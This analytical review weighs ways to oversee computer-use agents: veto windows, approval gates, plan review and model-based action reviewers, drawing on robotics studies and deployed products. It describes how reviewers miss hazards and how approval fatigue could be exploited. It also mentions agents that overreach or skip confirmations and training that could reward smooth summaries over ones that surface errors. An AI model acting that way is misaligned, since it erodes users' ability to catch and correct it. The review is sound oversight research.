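The display made no difference to the number of failures when the position was accurate. When the position was shifted, people who could see the planned grasp quickly moved their hand to it and held still, while those without the display kept adjusting as the arm approached. The failure counts are small, and Newbury and colleagues report no significance test for them. The shifted conditions always came second, but that does not explain the difference the display made, because the researchers varied whether people had the display first or second.

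With the display on, participants' ratings of the robot on a five-point scale rose from 3.06 to 3.94 for trust, from 3.59 to 4.50 for predictability and from 3.78 to 4.31 for safety. They also found the task less mentally demanding. How fluent the interaction felt did not change significantly, although the paper's conclusion lists fluency among the improvements.

This result is the strongest support for previews in the robot experiments, because the display helped people deal with errors. The conditions were favourable, though. Participants held the cube, so they knew exactly where it was, and a wireframe ten centimetres away was obviously wrong. They could also compensate by moving their hand, without stopping the robot.

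The software in *CoRI* (Wang, Küçüktabak and colleagues, 2025) uses speech instead of a visual display to describe a robot's planned movement to the person the robot is about to touch. It first divides the plan into segments, with a break wherever the gripper opens or closes, contact starts or ends, or the robot pauses for more than two seconds. It then draws each segment on the robot's camera image, and an AI model that can interpret images describes the drawing. A second model turns the descriptions into one spoken sentence per segment.

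Sixteen people each took part in eighteen trials with two robots. The robots moved a dry washcloth along the participant's arm, pretended to shave it, or fed them with a spoon. In a third of the trials, CoRI spoke. In another third, the robot said a fixed sentence naming the nearest body part, such as "I'm moving towards your left elbow". In the rest, the robot was silent.

On a seven-point scale, participants rated CoRI significantly higher than silence for understanding what the robot would do and predicting its next action. They also rated it higher than the fixed sentence on those questions and on four more about the quality of the communication. Wang and colleagues then used a language model to estimate whether a detailed description of what the robot was going to do supported each sentence. CoRI averaged 0.95 out of 1 on all three tasks, while the fixed sentence scored between 0.69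 and 0.88.

The fixed sentence is the closest thing in these experiments to a bare outline, since it gives little more than the location of the next movement. The ratings suggest that people also want to know how the robot will move, why, and whether they need to do anything, such as take a bite. But participants rated their own understanding and did not have to spot or stop a wrong movement. Wang and colleagues also did not measure trust or how safe people felt.

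### Watching with a stop button

In all of these experiments, the person had their own work to do or was taking part in the robot's. A user watching an agent through a live view is more like what Pascher and colleagues call an observer, whose main job is to supervise and be ready to take over. Observers are the most common audience in their review, with 94 of the 172 signals.

*Communicating and controlling robot arm motion intent through mixed-reality head-mounted displays* (Rosen, Whitney and colleagues, 2019) gave people that role. Thirty-two participants judged whether a robot arm would hit blocks on a table. The researchers arranged the blocks so that nobody could see all of them from one place. Half of the fourteen movements ended in a collision, although the participants did not know that.

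Each participant made the judgements in three ways. In one, they watched the real arm move and pressed a stop button if they thought it was going to hit something, which is equivalent to watching a computer-use agent through a plain live view with a stop control. In the other two, the arm stayed still and they saw a trail of its future positions, either on a computer monitor or through a headset that placed the trail in the real workspace. The trail stayed visible until they answered.

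The researchers measured accuracy and sensitivity, or d′. Sensitivity compares how often people correctly predict a collision with how often they predict one that does not happen, which corrects for people who say "collision" most of the time. A d′ of zero means people cannot tell when a collision will happen.

| | Watching with a stop button | Planned path on a monitor | Planned path in the headset |
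|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 60% | 66% | 76% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.79 | 0.94 | 1.79 |
| Mean time to judge | not comparable | 19.39 s | 11.95 s |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 37.11 | 42.32 | 35.39 |

Guessing would have given 50%, so people with only a stop button did little better than chance. The headset was significantly more accurate than both alternatives and faster than the monitor. (An earlier version of the paper, *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*, gives the time saved as 62% where the 2019 version has 38%. The saving is 7.4 seconds out of 19.39, so 38% is right.)

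The monitor showed the planned movement in advance, but it was not significantly better than watching with a stop button. Participants complained that moving the viewpoint with a mouse was cumbersome and confusing. So advance information helped people only when it appeared in the place they had to judge. This is good evidence for marking the target rather than describing it elsewhere, although the headset also spared participants from steering a virtual camera.

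The comparison with the stop button is weaker because participants always did the stop-button condition first and saw the same fourteen movements in all three conditions. They had already watched the arm make each movement before they judged its planned path, so they could have remembered some of the collisions. This does not affect the comparison between the monitor and the headset, because half of the participants used the monitor first and the other half used the headset first.

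Rosen and colleagues also did not test a veto window. Their system uses an approval gate, in which the robot shows its planned movement and waits until the user says "move". In the experiment, the path stayed on display for as long as the participant needed, about twelve seconds on average in the headset, and no movement followed. The results show that people judge a robot's plan better when they see it in place, but not that they would judge it as well with a timer running or that the robot should go ahead if they said nothing.

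### Announcing an action before or after it happens

The robot experiments mostly compare a display with no display, or with a poorer one. None of the robot studies above gives some people a message just before the action and others the same message just after it, which would show whether timing matters. If the two groups did equally well, the benefit would come from the explanation, and a running commentary would work as well as a preview. CoRI mixes the timing of its messages, speaking the first sentence before the robot moves but timing each later one so that the movement begins halfway through it.

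An automated car is a natural place to try showing the next action. The car can announce a lane change before or after it happens, and the passenger's role is close to that of an agent's user, because they judge the manoeuvre without making it or having to step out of its way. Pascher and colleagues left cars out of their count but briefly compare the two fields. Car displays mainly use text, symbols and sound, which are unregistered signals, and mostly report the vehicle's state, such as whether it is cruising or yielding, or advise pedestrians. Pascher and colleagues also mention a study by Colley and colleagues in which showing passengers what the car had detected and missed could bring their trust closer to the car's real abilities without much mental effort.

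What a study measures matters as much as the timing. A passenger who hears "changing lanes" in advance will probably be less startled and may trust the car more, whether or not the lane change is a good idea. Higher trust would support announcing manoeuvres early, but it would not show that anyone could prevent a bad one. To test that, researchers have to include some bad manoeuvres and count how many people stop them. Similarly, a user may like an agent's previews and feel more in control with them without ever catching an error.

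### What carries over to a screen

In some ways a screen suits previews better than a workshop does. Rosen and colleagues saw their headset images drift by several centimetres over long use, and the headset in the corridor experiment sometimes lost track of its position. On a web page, a program that knows which element the agent has chosen can outline it exactly. The user also doesn't need to work out depth or walk around a table. The monitor did badly in Rosen's experiment because it flattened a three-dimensional scene, which isn't a problem for a web page because it is already flat.

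Krishnan, Lin and Li (2023) studied a setup closer to an agent's live view. Eighteen people controlled or supervised a remote robot as it moved an object around an obstacle. They saw cues, such as target hints and the robot's intentions, drawn over its camera view. The study examined which cues people preferred, so it does not show whether the cues helped anyone catch a mistake.

A mark helps people locate the target early, and this is the finding that transfers best to computer-use agents. In the handover experiment, people saw that the planned grasp was in the wrong place and corrected for it. Similarly, if an outline misses the insurance box, the user can see the grounding error without knowing what the agent was thinking.

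The coordination benefits may also carry over, but only for people who work on the same page as the agent rather than just watch it. Someone correcting their address in a form can see that the agent is about to type in the next field and stay out of it, much as the bead-stringers stepped away before the drone arrived.

A robot takes several seconds to move, while a click is almost instantaneous. Even without a display, the people in Rosen's experiment got some notice of where the arm was heading, which helped them decide when to use the stop button. A click in a plain live view gives no such notice, so a preview could make a bigger difference on a screen than it did with the robot.

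However, people can react to a robot after it has started moving. Newbury's team slowed the arm over the last seven centimetres to give the participant and the experimenter time to respond, and the wheeled robot in the corridor backed away from people. Harm could therefore still be avoided if a participant overlooked a display. But a user who overlooks the mark on "Continue" can correct the error only if the next page offers a way to remove the insurance.

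The larger difference is in what people have to judge. The display in Rosen's experiment showed all the positions people needed to tell whether an arm would hit a block, yet those using the headset were wrong about a quarter of the time, even with no time limit. To judge whether an agent should click "Continue", people need to know what the user asked for and what the airline's site will do in response, and an outline around the button shows neither.

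In Dragan's terms, a preview that marks "Continue" is legible because the agent's immediate aim is obvious, and the step is predictable because a user would expect it of an agent that is booking a flight. Clicking it will still buy insurance that the user ruled out. A strange action, such as a click on an advertisement, attracts attention because it doesn't fit the goal, but an ordinary action with an unwanted side effect does fit, and a mark that confirms the user's expectation may even make them less likely to look further.

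Robotics offers little help with this because its displays mostly show where the robot itself will move. Pascher and colleagues counted 75 signals that showed the robot's own movements and only 18 that showed what it was about to do to the things around it, such as which object it would pick up. Nearly every click by a computer-use agent is an action of the second kind. The displays also don't usually show what the robot has failed to notice. According to *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (2025), they make a robot's plans visible but do not directly address how people understand the limits of what it can see. Similarly, the mark on "Continue" doesn't show what the agent has failed to notice.

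One answer is to put more into the preview. The CoRI ratings suggest that people value a sentence about purpose and effect more than a bare location, so an agent might add "This also accepts travel insurance" to its outline. But if the model that chose the click missed the ticked insurance box, it will probably leave the insurance out of the description too. A program that reads the state of every box directly from the page could list it anyway. This would work for ticked boxes and prices, but less well for effects that do not appear on the page, such as the site starting to send marketing emails.

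The robot experiments also provide almost no evidence about what should happen when the viewer does not respond. The bead-stringers had to make way for the drone, and the wheeled robot reacted only to people in front of it. In the handover experiment, the person started each handover with a voice command. Rosen's robot waited for approval. None of these robots held an action for a few seconds and then went ahead unless someone objected. The direct evidence for that rule is still the small CowPilot trial, in which CowPilot's own developers were the users.

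Letting an action run by default also depends on users staying alert, and the ratings in these experiments give some reason for concern. Newbury's participants trusted the robot more when they could see its planned grasp, which was reasonable because the display let them make up for its errors. A long series of correct marks could build the same trust in an agent's user who has no practical way of spotting the errors that matter. Half of the movements in Rosen's experiment ended in a collision, so participants had good reason to keep looking. A user has far less reason to do so when an agent makes one mistake in thirty steps. Experiments on supervising computer-use agents can test this more directly.

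The argument works best for actions whose effect is plain from the target. If the user asked for a flight on 15 June and the preview outlines the 14th in a calendar, the user can see the mistake from the outline alone. The same is true of a seat on a seating plan or a name in a list of passengers. It is partly true of a text field, if the preview shows the proposed value. The user can see that the correct phone number is going into the phone field, but they also have to notice the word "optional" and remember that they would rather not share it. When the agent is about to click "Continue", the outline is around the right button, but the reason to stop the click is somewhere else on the page.

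## The case for waiting for approval

With a veto window, the agent proceeds unless the user objects. A user who agrees with the preview of "Continue" does nothing, and so does a user who has left to answer the door. The software can't distinguish the two cases, so a distracted user authorises every action previewed in the meantime.

An approval gate keeps the agent from acting until the user responds. A user who comes back later can usually still approve the action, but insurance that the agent has already bought is harder to undo. The argument is that busy people will mostly not respond, so not responding should be safe.

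Let p be the chance that the viewer is paying attention when a wrong action comes up, and q the chance that an attentive viewer recognises the mistake in time. A veto window stops the action only if both happen, with probability pq. A gate holds the action until the person answers, so it stops the action with probability g, the chance that they recognise the mistake when they answer. The gate therefore does better as long as g is larger than pq. To take invented figures, someone who watches half the time and recognises 80% of the mistakes they see would stop 40% of all mistakes under a veto window. If they judged just as well when asked, a gate would stop 80%.

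With an approval gate, the person also doesn't have to watch the agent. They can close the laptop and answer a request on their phone, which would be hard if a preview gave them only five seconds' notice.

A gate also records the user's decision. Microsoft warns in its documentation for Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents, that an organisation's data store and audit logs may keep people's answers to an agent's requests. The warning is about privacy, but the same logs could show who agreed to an action and when. If an action goes ahead after a veto window, the log can show only that nobody objected. However, an approval is weak evidence if the request was vague. For example, the log entry "User approved: click Continue" does not establish that the user agreed to insurance.

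### What a request has to show

Someone who has not been watching knows only what the request tells them. To judge an action, they need four things.

| Part of the request | Why the person needs it | At the checkout |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Two buttons can have the same label | The "Continue" button under the fare summary |
| Value | The right field can receive the wrong text | The phone number, and the word "optional" beside the field |
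| Recipient or amount | It shows who receives the data or money, and how much | The airline, and the total including insurance |
| Effect | The label on the button often omits it | "Accepts travel insurance and opens the payment page" |

Operator, a browser agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, asked for approval in words. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) gives two examples. In one, the agent has drafted an email requesting a password reset, names the recipient and asks whether to send it. In the other, it has selected all the emails under a GitHub notifications label and asks whether to delete them. The first question includes nearly everything the user needs to know, especially with the draft open on the screen. The second leaves out how many emails the agent will delete and whether the user can recover them.

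DevRev, a software company, shows more technical detail in the approval prompts of its agent, Computer. The user sees the proposed call with its arguments and a short description, and can approve or reject it. Exact arguments help when they include a file name or a web address. For a click, they may be only a pair of coordinates, and few people could judge "click at 640, 912".

Microsoft's request can arrive by email. It names the agent and the tool, links to the run, gives a deadline and shows the agent's question above a box where the reviewer types Yes or No. The form has no field for a target, value or amount, so the reviewer sees these only by following the link or if the model includes them in its question.

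A sentence about the agent's next action can state an amount or effect that the button's label leaves out, and the user can read it away from the page. But it describes only what the model intends, so the user also needs a mark on the page to see where the click will land. An approval request with both lets the user compare them. If the sentence reads "Untick travel insurance" but the outline surrounds the text beside the box, the user can see that the click will miss the box.

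### How deployed agents ask

OpenAI classified Operator's actions by how much harm they could do and how easily they could be reversed. In its example, the agent could search for shoes and go to the checkout, but it had to ask before completing the purchase. Operator refused some tasks altogether, such as trading stocks. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* also describes a takeover mode, in which users typed passwords and payment details themselves.

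OpenAI had reason to want these checks. When it ran the model without safeguards on 100 prompts resembling everyday uses, the model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to reverse within minutes. The other five were an email to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date and a wrong item in a food order.

With safeguards in place, Operator asked for confirmation in an average of 92% of the cases that called for it, across 607 test tasks. OpenAI also estimates that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%, but does not explain the calculation. The 92% figure does not measure how often a person who was asked would have noticed a mistake, such as the wrong date on a medication reminder.

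The security researcher Johann Rehberger obtained a copy of Operator's instructions, and Willison (2025) remarked that they made the agent ask for confirmation a lot. According to *OpenAI Operator System Prompt*, a copy of the text that circulated online, the agent had to ask before the final step of any task with outside effects, but not before adding items to a cart "or other intermediate steps". At the airline checkout, this instruction would allow the agent to click "Continue" without asking. The agent would ask the user only at payment, when the insurance was already in the order.

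Operator also had a watch mode for certain websites where mistakes could do more damage, such as email services. The agent paused if the user became inactive or left the page, and the user could resume the task on returning. Watch mode did not ask the user to approve individual actions, so the agent continued as long as the user was active on the page and did not intervene. But a user can be active without supervising the agent, for example by idly scrolling the page during a phone call.

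OpenAI later merged Operator into ChatGPT agent. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the new agent kept watch mode, which stayed on for the rest of a task once the agent was using a sensitive site, such as an email or bank account. In OpenAI's tests, the agent asked for approval before every financial transaction and in 91% of the cases that called for it, a figure the company considers an underestimate. However, according to AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in a catalogue of deployed agents, the agent could in some cases go ahead if it asked for feedback and got none. Checking out a cart still required the user's input.

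OpenAI has since withdrawn that product too, and its help page *ChatGPT agent* directs users to ChatGPT Work. ChatGPT Work's cloud browser runs on a remote computer and keeps working after the user leaves the conversation or turns off their phone. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes how the agent pauses and asks in the chat before it confirms a booking, makes a payment or does something else that would be hard to reverse. The page does not mention a watch mode, which would make little sense for a task that continues without the user. Permission to use a website is separate, so a user who has allowed the airline's site must still confirm the payment.

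Microsoft also treats an unanswered request as a refusal in Copilot Studio, where the feature is still in preview. The run stays on hold until the deadline given in the email, then stops.

Developers can make an approval step automatic, sometimes without much thought. OpenAI's interface for computer use can return safety checks for the developer's software to acknowledge. Steel, a company that runs browsers for AI agents, publishes a guide called *Drive a browser with OpenAI Computer Use*, which includes starter code that acknowledges these checks automatically unless the developer changes a setting.

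### Approval fatigue

The main objection to approval gates is approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests carefully as they pile up. A user who has approved twenty harmless steps of a booking may, out of habit, also approve the step that accepts the insurance. Frequent requests also slow the agent down. One early user of Operator, quoted by Futurism, called the agent "simply too slow" and was annoyed that it also failed to ask for help when it clearly needed to.

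*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) illustrates the objection with two guards, programs that decide which of a coding agent's actions need human approval. One sends its reviewer five requests a day and the other sends five hundred. The second guard's reviewer may be approving everything by the three-hundredth harmless request, even though that guard looks safer.

Turan turned this into a simulation. The guard gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold run at once, and the rest go to a reviewer, whose reliability after ℓ requests is

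r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests they can handle before tiring. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer judges the first 25 requests perfectly, has a 60% chance of catching a dangerous action at the 45th, and has a 20% chance from the 65th onward. With a lower threshold, the reviewer sees more of the dangerous actions but also tires sooner.

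Turan used 125 example actions from coding work, chosen to include many hard cases, such as installing a package or deploying to a test server. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block, and counted the last two groups as dangerous. Turan then ran the simulation with different thresholds for reviewers at three levels of capacity.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send for approval | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through when everything needed approval |
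|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, asking for approval of every action let more dangerous actions through than asking for approval of roughly two-thirds of them. Turan adds that an attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding a harmful request among harmless ones.

Nobody measured this effect in people. Turan assumed that reviewers tire, chose how fast, and says the result follows from that assumption. If the simulated reviewer never tired, asking about every action would let no dangerous ones through. The formula also counts requests without allowing for rest, so it fits one long sitting better than a few requests spread over a day. Turan presents the model as a reason to run a human study, and it is good evidence only that fatigue could make more oversight less safe. Two-thirds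 of Turan's actions were dangerous by design, so a designer can't use the best share of actions to ask about to decide how often to interrupt a flight booking.

The model has no veto window, so it cannot show whether fatigue ever makes a gate the worse choice. Fatigue lowers g, and the gate becomes the worse choice if g falls below pq. If a user approves without reading, the action runs, just as it would if they ignored a veto window, but the log also shows that they agreed. Fatigue can affect a veto window too, because watching thirty previews is also tiring.

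### Fewer gates, and what that concedes

The obvious reply is to ask for approval less often. Asking can be worthwhile before a payment, a deletion or a message to someone else, even if it is pointless before a scroll. OpenAI's products take this approach, as does Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research prototype, with what its developers call action guards. In OpenAI's booking demo for developers, the agent fills in a reservation and asks for approval before submitting it. A thirty-step flight booking might then produce one or two requests, few enough that a user can reasonably read them with care.

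With this reply, supporters of gates largely give up requiring approval for routine clicks. If only the payment waits for approval, the other twenty-nine actions run without it, and a person who wants any chance to stop them needs a veto window or must pause the agent quickly. Supporters of gates and of veto windows then disagree mainly about the few steps that matter, and one agent can use both rules.

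It also requires deciding in advance which steps matter. In the products described here, the model largely makes that decision, and it sometimes gets it wrong. At Operator's 92%, the agent fails to ask in about one in twelve cases where it should. Microsoft warns that its requests may not appear when a person would want them and that nobody should rely on them as a fail-safe. A fixed rule for each tool is more dependable, but it can't distinguish clicking "Continue" from clicking "Pay", because the agent uses the same tool for both.

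On Turan's difficult cases, the guard could catch every dangerous action only by also flagging nearly every safe one. People may also disagree about which actions are safe. Turan had a language model label the actions as three different reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected from chance and 1 is complete agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. Because a model played all three reviewers, this is only weak evidence of how much human reviewers would disagree. Turan alone supplied the labels used as the standard.

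Standing permissions are another way to cut the number of requests. DevRev's users can approve a call for the rest of a session. In the Codex app, OpenAI's agent for coding and other computer work, a user can choose "Always allow" for a program, although OpenAI's *Computer Use* advises staying present for payment and credential settings. With a standing permission, the user consents to actions they haven't seen. A single approval can be similarly broad. In its current developer guide, OpenAI recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model operate the screen by writing code, and one piece of code can combine several actions. Approving the code approves all of them, unless the developer makes it stop before the one that matters.

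At the airline checkout, the outcome depends on the rule and on what the user is doing.

| The user is ... | Veto window on every action | Approval gate on every action | Approval gate on the payment only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Away | The agent enters the phone number, accepts the insurance and pays | The agent makes no entries until the user returns | The agent enters the number, accepts the insurance and waits to pay |
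| Present but not reading | The same, with no objection on record | The same purchase, with about thirty approvals on record | The same purchase, with one approval on record |
| Reading carefully | Can stop the number or the insurance if they spot the problem in time | Can refuse either, with no time limit | Can refuse the insurance if the request lists it, but the airline already has the number |

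Requiring approval for every action has the best outcome if the user is away or careful, but it is also the option most likely to make a careful user stop reading the requests. Requiring approval only for payments means far fewer requests and still protects the user's money, as long as the payment request lists the insurance separately.

It does not protect the phone number. OpenAI's developer guide counts typing sensitive information into a form as sending it, so the agent should ask before it types. Turan's cautious and pragmatic reviewers would probably disagree about whether a phone number in an optional field is sensitive enough to justify a request.

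## The case for overseeing something other than the single step

A veto window and an approval gate both have the person judge one action at a time. Some designers think an action is too small a unit to judge. The user at the checkout wants one particular flight with no extras, and most of the thirty clicks don't affect whether they get it. They could agree on those terms with the agent before it starts and read the order summary before it pays, without previewing the steps in between.

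A plan is also much shorter than the actions that carry it out. In *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), the person and the agent agree on a plan before any work begins. The median plan had two steps on three of the paper's four benchmarks.

People who hold this view also doubt that anyone watches an agent continuously. If they are right, a mark that appears for five seconds usually goes unseen. They would have people review the plan, a few decisions or the result, and let software check the individual actions.

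### How closely people watch

Most of the evidence on watching agents work comes from software developers. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers set limits in advance, planned with the agent and reviewed its work afterwards, but they rarely watched it work. They talked most about the review. Most never chose to look at the agent's reasoning while it ran, and those who did only skimmed it. They tended to notice trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long.

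Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that the developers watched so little because they had already cut the work into small pieces. Each run ended quickly, and the developer could check the result right away. If so, these developers had arranged their work so that they didn't need to watch, and the interviews don't show that people refuse to watch agents.

The interviews also raise a doubt about pausing. Two developers described correcting an agent mid-run as inefficient and unreliable, and one of them usually stopped it, rewrote the request and started again. A user can't always start over with a booking, because the site may already be holding a seat.

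Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) give newer and broader figures in *Let the Agent Do It?*. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then ran a survey, in which 107 people answered the questions about oversight. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

| How they oversee an agent | Share |
|---|---|
| Interrupt, redirect or stop it when necessary | 69.2% |
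| Check the result once it has finished | 52.3% |
| Set limits in advance | 50.5% |
| Let it run with little active monitoring | 40.2% |
| Review its changes step by step | 30.8% |

The 40.2% supports the claim that many people don't watch. But more than two-thirds sometimes interrupt, which they could hardly do without watching at least some of the time. The survey doesn't show how often people watch or interrupt, but 70.1% oversee the agent more closely when the work is important or risky. People may therefore look at a preview of a payment even if they ignore a preview of a routine scroll.

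Both studies are about software work, where reviewing afterwards is reasonable. A coding agent's mistakes are mostly in files, and a developer can compare the old and new versions and restore the old one. One of Salerno's interviewees relied on backups and version control for this reason. Airline customers have no comparable tools, so a user who checks only at the end may find a mistake they can't undo.

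Apple researchers studied tasks closer to the flight booking. In *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which 20 people typed requests to a web agent while a researcher secretly did the agent's clicking. A companion paper, *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2025), reports that each 90-minute session had six tasks in holiday-rental booking or online shopping. The researchers deliberately included ambiguous requests, errors and high-risk steps.

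heise online's *Apple Study* summarises research in which people preferred a less powerful but transparent agent to a more powerful one that hid its workings. That favours showing people more. However, the participants had come to use an agent and had nothing else to do, so their preference is a poor guide to whether they would watch one when they were busy.

Cheng and colleagues built a taxonomy from existing agents and interviews with practitioners. It lists "showing next action" only as a way to explain what the agent is doing, but it lists the overall plan both as an explanation and under user control, as something the user can review and edit.

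### Agreeing on the plan

In Magentic-UI, the lead agent, the Orchestrator, reads the request and asks a question if the request is unclear. It then drafts a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language, each with a title, some details and the name of the specialised agent that will carry it out. The user can edit the steps directly, describe the changes they want or request a new plan. Execution doesn't start until the user accepts the plan. After that, the Orchestrator repeatedly checks whether the current step is finished and whether the plan still works. The user must also approve any new plan.

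Plan review is therefore an approval gate at the start of the task, when the user is still at the screen and no fare is about to expire. Mozannar and colleagues expect it to be worth the effort because a task can run for minutes or hours, and a misunderstanding is much easier to fix before the run than after it. In their example, a user asks for a laptop charger and the agent plans to search Amazon. The request is clear, but the user knows something the agent doesn't, which is that only the manufacturer sells the official charger.

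The plan for the flight might be "Find the flight on the airline's site" and "Book it, adding no extras". The user could add "Leave optional fields empty". That instruction would cover the phone number, which an approval gate on the payment does not protect, and would also apply to every other form in the booking.

Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 people use Magentic-UI to order a pizza, collect tuna recipes and price aquarium passes at the same time. The participants often edited the plan to add their own preferences. Five said they would want to use such a system to run several tasks at once, and one of them said that watching the agent the whole time "defeats the whole purpose".

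Other observations from the same sessions are less encouraging. Three participants were disappointed that the agent did not adopt their changes to the plan, and two had trouble working out what it had done while they were busy elsewhere. People also accepted mistakes they had noticed, which limits how much checking the result can help. One got five of the six recipes and thought that was probably good enough. Another saw that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial site and decided to trust it anyway.

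To estimate how much a little human help improves results, the researchers also replaced the person with a language model and tested Magentic-UI on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions an agent answers by browsing and reading files. Working alone, Magentic-UI got 30.3% right. With a simulated user who had extra information about each question, it got 51.9% right, although it asked for help in only 10% of the tasks. The gain is weaker evidence for plan review than it appears, because the extra information included a plan that a person had written for solving the question, and in 18% of the tasks the simulated user supplied the final answer itself. GAIA also scores only the answer, so the test could not detect unwanted side effects.

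A good plan can also make people less careful later. Several developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done, and judged the output partly by how sensible the plan looked. However, another developer said the agent sometimes followed instructions and sometimes went off on a tangent.

### Stopping at a few decisions

A design can also let most actions run without approval and ask the user only about the few that matter. Magentic-UI does this with action guards. The developer rates each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is rated "always", so the agent has to ask first, while scrolling is rated "never" and goes ahead. Clicking a button is rated "maybe", so a language model decides whether that particular click needs the user's approval.

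Nearly all consequential actions on a website are button clicks, so the model has to make nearly every important decision. At a checkout, for example, it would have to work out that clicking "Continue" accepts insurance.

Participants disagreed about when the agent should ask for approval. Half thought it didn't need to ask before adding an item to a cart, while others wanted it to ask more often than strictly necessary. Four wanted a third option besides yes and no, so they could change the plan at that point instead of just refusing.

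An action guard looks for harm, but a harmless step can still involve a choice that the user would rather make. Magentic-UI's Orchestrator has instructions to do its best without the user and to ask only when it needs clarification or is stuck. Several participants wanted it to ask more questions, and one suggested that an agent looking for restaurants should ask about budget and diet.

Morae, a web agent that Peng and colleagues presented in 2025, pauses at such choices. It is designed for blind and low-vision people, who may never learn what else was on the page. In an earlier field study, one such user asked an agent for the cheapest sparkling water, and it picked one of several at the same price without mentioning the others. Morae uses a model to compare the request with the page, and it stops to ask when several options fit. In a test, blind and low-vision participants completed more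 tasks with Morae than with other agents, including Operator, and chose options that suited them better.

Those measures concern preferences, and the test did not examine whether participants could stop a wrong click. Morae's method also depends on the model detecting a choice. Morae might well stop at an optional phone field, but if the model misses the ticked insurance box, nothing would trigger a pause there.

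Salerno and colleagues summarise two experiments relevant to where an agent should pause for confirmation. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the 48 participants preferred confirmations at intermediate points in a task to a single confirmation at the end, when an early error can force a restart. Yan had 113 people supervise a simulated day of agent actions in one of three ways: approving each action, leaving the review to a model, or writing their own rules in advance. The people who wrote rules blocked less overreach than either of the other groups. They had set most of their rules to "ask", which sent the decisions back to them during the run. Across the experiment, a person had explicitly approved most of the actions that overreached, so the result gives little support to approval gates either.

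### Letting software judge the action

The program that holds an action for a preview can send it to another model instead of to a person. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026), in *OSGuard*, tested reviewers of this kind. For each proposed action, the reviewer receives

x = (u, s_{t−1}, a_t),

where u is the user's original instruction, s_{t−1} is the screen just before the action, as a screenshot and an accessibility tree, and a_t is the action itself. The reviewer classes the action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. If it blocks the action, it returns a short explanation and the agent proposes another. After three blocked proposals on the same screen, the task ends.

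The reviewer has roughly the same information as a person watching a preview, and it checks every action without lapses in attention. People labelled 324 actions for the test, and the best reviewer, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, matched their labels on 79.9%.

The best reviewer was least accurate when the danger came from the state of the screen, judging only 50% of 58 such actions correctly. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan took ordinary desktop tasks and changed the surroundings but not the instruction. In one, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history, but the history also contains entries from other sites, which the agent should leave alone. Clearing everything is quicker and looks like progress. Because 31 of the 58 actions were fine, a reviewer that allowed everything would have scored 53%.

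The researchers then ran an agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on all 45 altered tasks, with and without that reviewer.

| | Agent alone | Agent with reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Finished safely | 62.2% | 62.2% |
| Finished, but broke a safety condition | 37.8% | 33.3% |
| Stopped after repeated blocks | not applicable | 4.4% |

With the reviewer, the number of unsafe runs fell from 17 to 15. The reviewer turned one unsafe run into a safe one and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that had succeeded without it. The agent and the reviewer came from different companies, so the missed hazards were not a case of one model repeating its own mistake. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan conclude that the hazards that mislead agents are also hard for reviewers to recognise.

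The ticked insurance box is the same kind of hazard. The instruction is harmless, the click advances the task, and the problem is elsewhere on the screen. The test was small, though, and used desktop programs rather than shopping sites. The models were from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

A reviewer can be a short program instead of a model. A program that compares the total on the page with the advertised fare would catch the insurance every time, but it would miss the phone number because it catches only the problems someone thought to check for.

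Users also have little way of finding out how independent a product's checks are. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public documents about agent systems, mostly research papers. Monitoring records were clearly visible in 37, but only six made clear where checkpoints fall, and only four made clear whether the validator is independent of the agent that did the work. Shi and DiFranzo acknowledge that the systems may have controls their makers don't describe. But they also point out that the system that acted may generate the explanation and the validation that justify its action, and a user who reads "checked" on the screen can't tell whether this has happened.

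### Whether overseeing wears down the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", which is a deeper problem than a lack of attention. To catch an agent's mistake, a person has to understand the task, keep track of what the agent is doing and be ready to doubt it. People keep these abilities through practice, but they get less of it as the agent does more, and the cases that still need a person are the rare and difficult ones. Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation.

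The paper adds that the damage could feed back into the agent. Developers often train models on people's reactions and may treat an approval as a sign of success. A tired user approves quickly, especially if the agent's summary is smooth and confident. Training on those approvals could reward smooth summaries over ones that help people find mistakes, giving the next user even less reason to look closely. The paper raises this loop as a possibility but does not measure it.

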